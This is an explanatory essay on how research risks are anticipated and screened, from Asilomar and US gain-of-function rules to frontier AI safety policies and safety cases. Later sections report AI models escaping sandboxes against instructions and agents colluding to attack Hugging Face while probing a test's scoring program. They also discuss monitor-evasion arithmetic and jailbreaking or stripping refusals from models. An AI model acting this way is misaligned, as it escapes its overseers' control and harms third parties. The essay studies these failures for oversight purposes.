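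Warnings that proved right are easy to collect in hindsight, but a fair count would include the false alarms. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, the American government was so preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that it went to war in Iraq. The war and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Terrorists only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the West Point military academy, traces part of this preoccupation to the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, a vivid event that made a whole category of harm seem imminent.

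In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had acted against a health or environmental risk that did not exist. They judged that only four were false alarms. Some of the other risks were still scientifically unsettled, so the true number of false alarms may be higher. The study does not give an error rate for warnings in general, because the researchers started from complaints about regulation rather than a complete list of warnings.

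### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of what a new technology may do to society. In 1972 the United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on technical subjects. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each study, its staff gathered an advisory panel of scientists, companies and affected groups, analysed the likely effects, and described several policies without recommending one. The office had produced about 750 reports by 1995, when a new majority in Congress closed it to save money.

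Some of this work was specific enough to check. In 1982 OTA warned that electronic messages could take much of the Postal Service's business. First-class mail kept growing until 2001 and has since fallen by more than half. The warning was right about the effect, but a postal manager who acted on it by cutting capacity in 1985 would have done so far too early. One example, especially one with a well-known outcome, isn't enough to estimate how often the 750 reports were right.

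Assessors also make nontechnical choices, such as whose losses to include and how to price clean air. Critics argue that companies and governments with a stake in a technology often influence these choices. Ian Barbour's *Technology, Environment, and Human Values* (1980) describes the harshest version of this criticism, that technology assessment is merely a defense of the technology by people who want to keep it.

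A report to a parliament may arrive after engineers have settled the design. In the 1980s, Dutch researchers therefore developed constructive technology assessment, in which assessors bring future users and other affected people into the design work. David Guston and others developed anticipatory governance at Arizona State University with nanotechnology in mind. It combines studies of possible futures with public discussion and places social scientists inside laboratories. Its advocates want to prepare institutions for several futures rather than predict which one will happen.

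Both methods make screening continuous. A social scientist who visited the student every month could ask about an odd result soon after it appeared, whereas a committee that read the proposal once would never hear of it. But the benefit of these visits is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the laboratory would have done without them. A visitor who depends on the laboratory's goodwill may also become reluctant to object.

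### Scenarios and early signs

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how an organisation would cope in each. The best-known success is that of the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers a scenario in which the oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had at least thought about what they would do.

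Planners can vary a few features of a scenario systematically, so that they don't consider only the futures that come easily to mind. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses this method for four classes of AI crisis. For a crisis involving cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intended the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether a human approved the decisive action. Each feature has two possible values, which gives eight scenarios.

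One of the eight combinations is an unintended attack, carried out without human approval by a system that only a few companies have. Some of the breaches that began in AI companies' own tests in 2026 fit this description. A planner who thought only about criminals would have missed it. But the grid combines only the features that somebody chose, so it cannot show that an important feature is missing.

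A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first, yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. A screener who reads a gripping account of how a project leads to disaster should therefore expect to overestimate the probability of that scenario.

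In horizon scanning, a team searches papers, patents and news for early signs of change, and specialists then vote on which ones deserve attention. William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, has led an annual scan for nature conservation since 2009. Ten years after the first scan, his group reviewed the 15 topics on its list. Microplastic pollution had become a widely recognised problem, while some other topics had developed much less. The review compared the list with later events, but it revealed little about what the group had overlooked. To find that out, a reviewer would have to start from the main conservation problems of 2019 and count how many were on the list.

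### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and works back to the causes. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The project leader tells the team that the project has ended in disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons, and then the team reads them out and revises the plan. People can voice doubts without seeming disloyal, because finding reasons for failure is the task.

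Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when told that it had definitely happened than when told that it might. The researchers did not test whether the extra reasons were correct. In a later experiment by Klein and colleagues, people who did a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it in other ways. Losing confidence helps an overconfident team, but it could mislead a screener who is already too suspicious.

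Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism in 2026. Casper, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the group assumed an attack large enough to meet its threshold for a major incident, then asked what kind of attack it would be and where the attackers would get help from AI. The attack would most likely be biological, chemical or digital, and the model would probably be either open-weight or a closed one with poor safeguards.

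The next step back is to ask how the attackers got a model to help them. They would have to trick a closed model with carefully written prompts. If the model were open, they might use it as it is, spend between hundreds and a few thousand dollars training away its refusals, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. According to Casper, a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 such copies.

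Each cause suggests a countermeasure. A developer can remove hazardous biology papers from the training data, so that a tricked model has less to reveal. It can also train the model to resist deceptive prompts, which Casper says usually takes more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. Finally, it can restrict users who keep asking about biological hazards. Developers of open models have far fewer reliable options. If prevention fails, the group hopes its analysis will at least lead to a better-informed debate after the first attack and so prevent a second.

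A screener could do this for the student's proposal in an afternoon. The screener might imagine that criminals have used the method to break into a hospital after copying the dataset from the paper's website. The screener could then approve the project on condition that the student shares the data only with known researchers.

Working back to a single cause has a weakness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain. In complex systems, accidents often have several causes that reinforce each other, and some of them, such as commercial pressure or a poor safety culture, do not appear in a simple chain of events. They prefer to ask how various factors contributed. They also break risk down as

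Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability,

where the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, move away from towns or give its workers protective clothing, and each change reduces one factor. In the hospital example, this would lead the screener to ask why the hospital was running software with known holes, as well as how the criminals got the dataset.

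A pre-mortem also can't show how likely a disaster is, because it starts by assuming that the disaster has happened. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research institute, observes that public debate often assumes AI will let terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. It argues that AI will also strengthen counterterrorism, often at some risk to privacy and civil liberties. Someone who starts by imagining a successful attack can easily overlook the attacks that better defences would stop. The Belfer group's list of causes is a good guide to which safeguards to build, but a government deciding how much to spend on them needs a separate estimate of the danger.

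### Lists of harms written by language models

Developers already have many checklists and forms for thinking about harm, including a Microsoft template mentioned in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reported that researchers had done little to test whether such forms work. In its classroom study, teams each completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version conducted job interviews. The study concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

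A form can prompt people to think about harm, and a language model can suggest examples. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the use of a model in *AHA!* (2023). Their program combined common AI problems, such as false accusations by a detector, with the people a system might affect, and turned each combination into the beginning of a short story. Crowd workers and a language model then completed the stories by describing the harm. The researchers examined 4,113 harms for five systems and found that the crowd and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone. This is good evidence for using both, although variety doesn't show that any of the harms will occur.

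*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar tool to the software people use to write prompts for AI applications. The tool finds news reports of past incidents that resemble the user's project. A language model also suggests uses for the application, then the people each use would affect, and then possible harms. The user can edit every suggestion. The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees, four of whom had expertise in responsible AI. Three of those four usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. On average, the ten found the AI's suggested uses more helpful than news of related incidents.

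Another 42 people then took part in an evaluation of the finished tool. After using it, they were better at identifying harms without help, and they thought more about users and indirect effects and less about the model itself. The study collected 895 harms, and three people from a group of seven rated each one for likelihood and severity. These ratings can separate plausible harms from far-fetched ones, but they are opinions about the future, and raters who share a blind spot will all give a low score to a harm that later matters.

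In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) compared the harms that language models suggested with those that journalists had reported. They collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news sites in 30 countries, of which about 19 per cent mentioned negative effects. A language model described each technology, leaving out anything negative. Other models then read each description and wrote one sentence stating a negative effect.

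Allaham and Diakopoulos assessed whether the answers were coherent, specific, relevant and plausible. Mistral-7B, a small open model they had fine-tuned on harms from the news, did about as well as GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. But GPT-4 and another general-purpose model missed some categories of harm that the fine-tuned models identified. A screener who relied on one leading model might therefore get a well-written list that omits a whole category of harm. Today's models are much stronger and may have fewer gaps, but a screener would have to test them to find out.

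News coverage is an imperfect standard for judging a model's predictions of harm. Ten countries published 84 per cent of the articles, and a model can match the coverage perfectly by repeating familiar worries. The harm a screener most needs to know about may be one that no journalist has reported yet.

Other tools connect new projects more directly with past harms. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. The paper also describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles, and ExploreGen, which suggests uses for a technology and assigns them to the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. Tools like these would help less the more a proposal differs from anything already in use.

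### How could anyone score these methods?

Suppose a screener lists 40 possible harms from a new system. Five years later, an independent record contains ten serious harms, eight of which were on the list. The list covered 80 per cent of the harms that occurred, but only 20 per cent of its items came true. Adding another 100 items might raise the coverage to 100 per cent but make the list useless to anyone deciding what to prevent. A fair score must therefore count both coverage and the share of items that came true. Scorers must also decide in advance how specific an item has to be, because an item like "loss of privacy" would match almost anything.

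Better still, each item could have a probability and a deadline, so that a reviewer could use the same scoring rules as in forecasting tournaments. In the Belfer interview, Casper expects an open-weight system to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which a reviewer can check. He also says that "something's eventually going to happen", which can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

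Even precise predictions will have to be checked against an incomplete record of harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gathers accounts of AI harms from the discussion site Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. By its own account, it probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. If predictions were checked against such a record, a screener who correctly predicted harm to elderly patients could be marked wrong because nobody had posted about it.

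A warning that prevents harm can look exaggerated afterwards. The damage to the ozone layer would have been far worse if governments had ignored Molina and Rowland, so a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would mark their warning down for exaggeration. A screener can reduce this problem by predicting what will happen if nobody acts, and by naming the steps leading to the disaster that a reviewer can check even if it never comes. For a refused project, the reviewer could look for a laboratory elsewhere that went ahead.

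Researchers could get a first result without waiting five years by taking AI projects from 2021, asking people or models to list the consequences, and comparing the lists with what has happened since. A language model would need training data that ended in 2021, because later data could contain the answers. People would be harder to test this way because they can't forget the last five years.

There is little evidence so far on how well these methods anticipate consequences. Mullins's study checked scenarios roughly, scoring only the forecasts definite enough to judge. Sutherland's group has compared one horizon scan with later events. Tests of pre-mortems and model-written lists have measured how many reasons people produce, how confident they feel or how plausible the items look, so there is evidence only that these methods can produce lists of possibilities. Such a list is still useful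 if the screener would otherwise not have thought of the harm.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, observed in the 1970s that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If this tendency were reliable, a screener could correct for it by revising predictions so that harms arrive later and are larger.

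Some cases fit Amara's law well. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but according to the economic historian Paul David, the large gains in American productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. OTA's warning about the post fits too. But supersonic passenger travel disappointed in the long run as well, and people mostly quote the law about technologies that succeeded. The law also doesn't specify how long the short run is, so people can make almost any history fit it.

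AI has recently broken the pattern of technologies developing more slowly than people expect. Superforecasters looking only three years ahead underestimated its progress, as the Mathematical Olympiad result showed. They were predicting an ability and not its social effects, which may still come slowly. But a screener who delayed precautions because harms usually come later than expected would be relying on a saying that nobody has properly tested.

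## How is research screened for danger now?

Biologists have screened experiments in advance for more than 50 years. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg could not show that it would be harmless, so he postponed the experiment.

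### Asilomar

By 1974 several laboratories could join DNA from different species. Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments of this kind until they knew more about the risks, and they generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

They had almost no data on the danger. They sorted experiments into rough classes of risk and recommended a level of containment for each, without trying to predict how each experiment would turn out. Some work needed only ordinary precautions, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For a few experiments, such as those with DNA from very dangerous germs, they thought no available containment was good enough. For the rest, containment reduced how much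 they had to predict, just as disconnecting a model from the network does for a screener of AI research.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It later relaxed them repeatedly, because a great many experiments had produced none of the feared epidemics. Many of the original restrictions were therefore unnecessary, but they were easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended, since NIH could lower a containment level by rewriting a document.

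NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace these guidelines, which cover genetic engineering. The new policy would cover all biological hazards in medical laboratories, including natural germs and toxins. It would also apply to every experiment with these hazards at an institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for it.

### From accidents to misuse

The scientists at Asilomar worried mainly about accidents and set deliberate misuse aside. An experiment published in 2001 made misuse harder to ignore. An Australian team had altered a mousepox virus, hoping to control mice as pests by making them infertile. Instead, the virus killed the mice, including many the team had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that somebody would try the same with a human virus. Two other scientists in Canberra, Arno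 Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier experiments had made the result predictable.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that experts review seven kinds of biological experiment in advance, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a germ spread. The American government adopted no such general rule until 2012, after two teams had changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped fund both projects. Its advisers first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in full. By the time the public debate about the danger began, the teams had already made the viruses and written up their methods.

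The 2012 policy required a review only if an experiment used one of 15 listed germs and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects. In 2014 the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function research on flu and two other viruses. Such research gives a germ a new or stronger ability. The government ended the pause in 2017 and set up a panel to review these projects one by one. The panel saw only a handful of projects in the years that followed. We can't tell from the count alone whether few dangerous proposals came in or the funders who chose what to refer were missing them.

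A 2024 policy combined the separate rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months.

### The American biology policy of 2026

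The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons the list of germs. Reviewers must consider any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or supplies, and ask whether the research might:

- make the agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or a vaccine against it
- help it resist treatment or avoid detection
- make it more stable or easier to spread
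- change which species or tissues it infects
- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreate an agent that no longer exists.

The government will not fund research that aims at, achieves or substantially risks one of these outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome must go to an independent national review body. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven categories were already in Fink's report. He welcomes the separate treatment of uncertain cases, because no list can cover everything biology will produce.

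The scientist who writes a proposal is the first to screen it. Applicants for federal money must state in writing whether their research falls into either category. If they think it may, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying. The funding agency checks the answers for the proposals it is considering and sends uncertain cases to the national body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. This body may also audit up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. An applicant who deliberately answers falsely can lose federal funding for up to five years.

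Penalties can discourage lying, but they can't help an honest applicant who fails to foresee a result. The 2012 policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment, because mousepox wasn't among the 15 listed agents. The 2026 definition does cover mousepox, but the Australian team was trying to make mice infertile and would have reported the danger only if it had expected a deadlier virus. Replacing a list of germs with a list of outcomes closes a gap in coverage, but it makes screening depend much more on prediction.

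The new policy also leaves the required level of risk vague. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose two reviewers agree that an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a virus spread more easily. If one sets the threshold for "non-trivial" at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, they will disagree about whether that outcome counts.

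The rules for unexpected results may therefore matter as much as the initial review. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This can work without officials foreseeing the result, but it depends on somebody in the laboratory recognising the danger before it causes harm.

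Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) object that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their objection is about false alarms, where harmless research is treated as dangerous, and it has some merit. The order of May 2025 suspended federally funded, potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and the suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. A harmless flu project that falls under the order may be delayed by well over a year.

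The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the government says such a ban would require new legislation. It also does not cover most purely computational research, even when it is used to design a new biological agent. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy acknowledges the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous projects. A group of officials will monitor the subject instead. A review that waits for laboratory work will come too late if the dangerous product is the design itself, which anyone can copy.

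### Why ethics boards ignore effects on society

American ethics boards approve research on human subjects before it begins. But under federal regulations, a board weighing a study's risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

The government wrote these rules after scandals in which researchers abused their subjects, most notoriously by leaving hundreds of Black men in Alabama without treatment for syphilis. The boards' job was to protect participants. A board that could also refuse a study because of its possible political effects would have had great power over what social scientists could ask.

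Elisa Hurley, then head of PRIM&R, an American organisation for people who oversee research ethics, questions whether this limit still makes sense. She argues that AI systems trained on data from an unequal society will reproduce its inequalities, and that nobody may notice because the systems are hard to interpret. She also mentions the man who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store in 2022 and cited genetics research to justify his racism. A board responsible only for the participants in that research would not have had to consider whether someone might use it that way.

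A reader replying to Hurley suggested a way around the rule. Boards must already consider the importance of the expected knowledge, which could be negative if people will use that knowledge to deny others benefits or put them in prison. But the same reader recalled a meeting that showed why the rule exists, where it became clear that some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Almost everyone agrees that a participant should not be poisoned, but a board that screened for effects on society would often have to take a side in a political dispute.

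### Impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers who don't study people rarely need an ethics board's approval. The first large attempt to make them write about harm came in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers to examine.

According to the organisers, 13 of about 9,500 submissions (roughly one in 700) went to the ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of these because of ethical concerns and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. Nobody independently checked a sample of the papers that weren't flagged, so it isn't possible to calculate how many risky papers the reviewers missed.

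Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read a sample of the statements and found that they differed widely in how specific they were and how certain the authors seemed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that a requirement like this needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. An author has little reason to describe a serious danger to the people deciding whether to accept the paper. Neither study tested whether the predicted consequences came true, which would have taken years.

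In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist that covers social impact along with topics such as reproducibility. Partnership on AI had argued that researchers don't need to list every possible harm in their statements and will get better at anticipating harm if they do it regularly. That is a reasonable aim for a teaching exercise, but a low standard for screening research. Conference reviewers also see a paper only after the research is over, and authors can publish the same work online without any conference's approval.

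### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review screens research earlier, before it is funded. The review began in 2020 with a large programme of AI grants. Researchers whose proposals have been chosen on merit write a short statement of the risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of professors from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only when the panel is satisfied.

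Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who set up the review, described its first year. The panel read 41 proposals. It sent 10 of the 35 smaller ones back for further discussion, three of them more than once, and eventually supported them all. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the choice of people consulted, dual use, and who was missing from the data. In a survey, 58 per cent of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

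The review evidently changes some research while changes are still easy to make. If the student with the fine-tuning proposal applied, the panel could ask for a plan to restrict access to the dataset before the student collected any data. But the survey measured researchers' opinions of the process, and nobody knows how many of the 41 projects would have done harm without it. If a panel never refuses a proposal, it may have improved each one until it was acceptable, or it may be unwilling to refuse colleagues.

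### The law before release

The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and used only for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use. The exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try certain high-risk systems on the public, such as software that ranks job applicants, must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved.

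The Act also places duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following its code of practice, which includes defining measurable levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these European duties and similar ones in California. The company applies the framework to models it has released to outsiders, but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight. OpenAI tests a model before releasing it and records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It does not need either government's approval for the training run that produces the model.

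### When companies must assess their models

The companies make that decision, and most follow rules they wrote themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a developer of leading AI models lists abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises certain safeguards if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. All twelve include safeguards for release, nine include conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

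These policies usually call for tests during training, before release and afterwards. The first version of OpenAI's policy, from December 2023, required tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The tests measure a model that already exists, and the company uses the results to judge whether it can safely continue. This avoids much of the difficulty of forecasting from a written proposal, but it works only if a model doesn't go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Some abilities have improved abruptly, so the tests have to be close enough together to leave a wide safety margin.

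OpenAI's current policy has two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" level in some area, the company must have safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", meaning that it creates a new route to severe harm with no real precedent, safeguards are required during development too. But OpenAI can only test for the Critical level after at least some of the training that gave the model the ability. To reduce this problem, OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out.

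The companies can also change their promises. METR's comparison used an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An AI company screens its own research and can rewrite the rules, unlike a biologist who disagrees with a funding agency.

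### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them to decide whether to develop AI systems as well as whether to release them. It counts training and fine-tuning as development.

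*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make for a system's safety: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The last is meant for systems much more powerful than today's. The other three could support a case for a training run, although each is harder to make before the run than after.

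Suppose a company wants to spend two months using reinforcement learning to train a model that has access to programming tools. The case would first specify the model, tools, length of run and any network connections it covers. The company could then use smaller runs to argue that the model will remain too weak to break out, but this argument no longer holds if training works better than expected. It could also use those runs as evidence that the model will behave well, although small models trained on insecure code sometimes showed no misalignment when larger ones did.

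The control argument depends least on predicting the model's character. Suppose that the sandbox fails to stop one escape attempt in 100 and that a monitor misses one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both, and a model that makes 200 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of escaping unnoticed. But the skill that defeats the sandbox may also help to deceive the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the chance over 200 attempts rises to about 63 per cent. A safety case that gave only the failure rate for a single attempt, or assumed independence without testing it, would be badly misleading about a model that tries repeatedly.

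The case should also state what would make it invalid. OpenAI's governance framework already requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might fail. For a training run, one such condition might be any successful contact with an outside computer, and the run would stop if that happened.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have borrowed this method. They argue that most AI safety cases justify a finished system by showing that testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers base their safety case on careful decisions made throughout the design, rather than on test results alone, and they keep revising it until the plane is retired. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start just as early, for example by considering the risks of a new kind of model before building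 it. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of training, because a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a recently completed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that caused the fire.

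Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a related worry that safety cases may harm a company's judgement, and he thinks developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides would presumably reject a safety case written by a team that will lose its training run if the argument fails, unless someone with nothing to gain had tried hard to refute it.

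### Failures that tests had missed

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

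In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on an internal message service. The task's public instructions were to post on a public site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries used the idea. The method was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

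OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The company then restored limited access. In an account published on 20 July, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

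### The attack on Hugging Face

On the same day, OpenAI found that other OpenAI agents had probably attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

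OpenAI had approved a test of how well AI agents could break into computers, run inside a closed environment. The general danger was obvious, and the company knew that another of its models had recently escaped a sandbox. It was less obvious that hundreds of agents might find a way to communicate and work together. A reviewer who assessed one isolated agent and multiplied the risk by 1,200 would have missed the risk from cooperation.

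The motive was perhaps easier to foresee, because developers already knew about reward hacking and the scoring program is a natural place to look for a way to cheat. If the reviewers had held a pre-mortem that began with "the agents attacked a real company", they might well have thought of this motive and seen a reason to test the isolation against many agents at once.

OpenAI had also misjudged which work to monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the company had sorted its work by risk, but it applied one of its most important safeguards mainly to the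 highest-risk class, so some dangerous work that it had misclassified was less protected.

### Reviews and pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Its staff then examined each kind of work to decide whether it could safely restart. Some work resumed under new controls, some needed changes first, and much of it was still waiting in mid-August. This was a fairly clear case of advance screening, but it was easier than screening a new proposal because the reviewers could inspect software and experiments that already existed.

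On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to look for bad behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

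Under the new rules, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work. The rules rightly put the burden of proof on staff, but up to an hour may pass before anyone stops the model, and the earlier model needed only about an hour to escape from its sandbox.

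Other companies had similar problems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

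OpenAI's new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself will decide how much confidence is enough.

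## How accurate would an automated screen of proposals have to be?

Human reviewers do almost all screening today, and they can't read everything closely. The National Institutes of Health alone received about 54,000 grant applications in 2022, according to Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* A program could read them all in a day or two. The value of its verdicts would depend on how often it makes mistakes and on how rare dangerous proposals are.

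### Tools for biology

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) responds to the new American rules on dangerous gain-of-function research. It recommends that federal agencies adopt objective, defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply to such research. It is a working paper, which RAND uses to invite comments before formal peer review.

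Reviewers seem to need clearer criteria. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, mention reports that scientists and NIH's policy office have had trouble applying the seven dangerous outcomes consistently. They suggest starting from what individual genes do. A gene that only helps a bacterium stick to human cells doesn't meet the criteria for any of the seven outcomes. But a gene that one research team transferred to a harmless cheese-making bacterium made it able to cause disease in mice. A program can look up a gene's known functions much more easily than it can judge whether an experiment is "dangerous".

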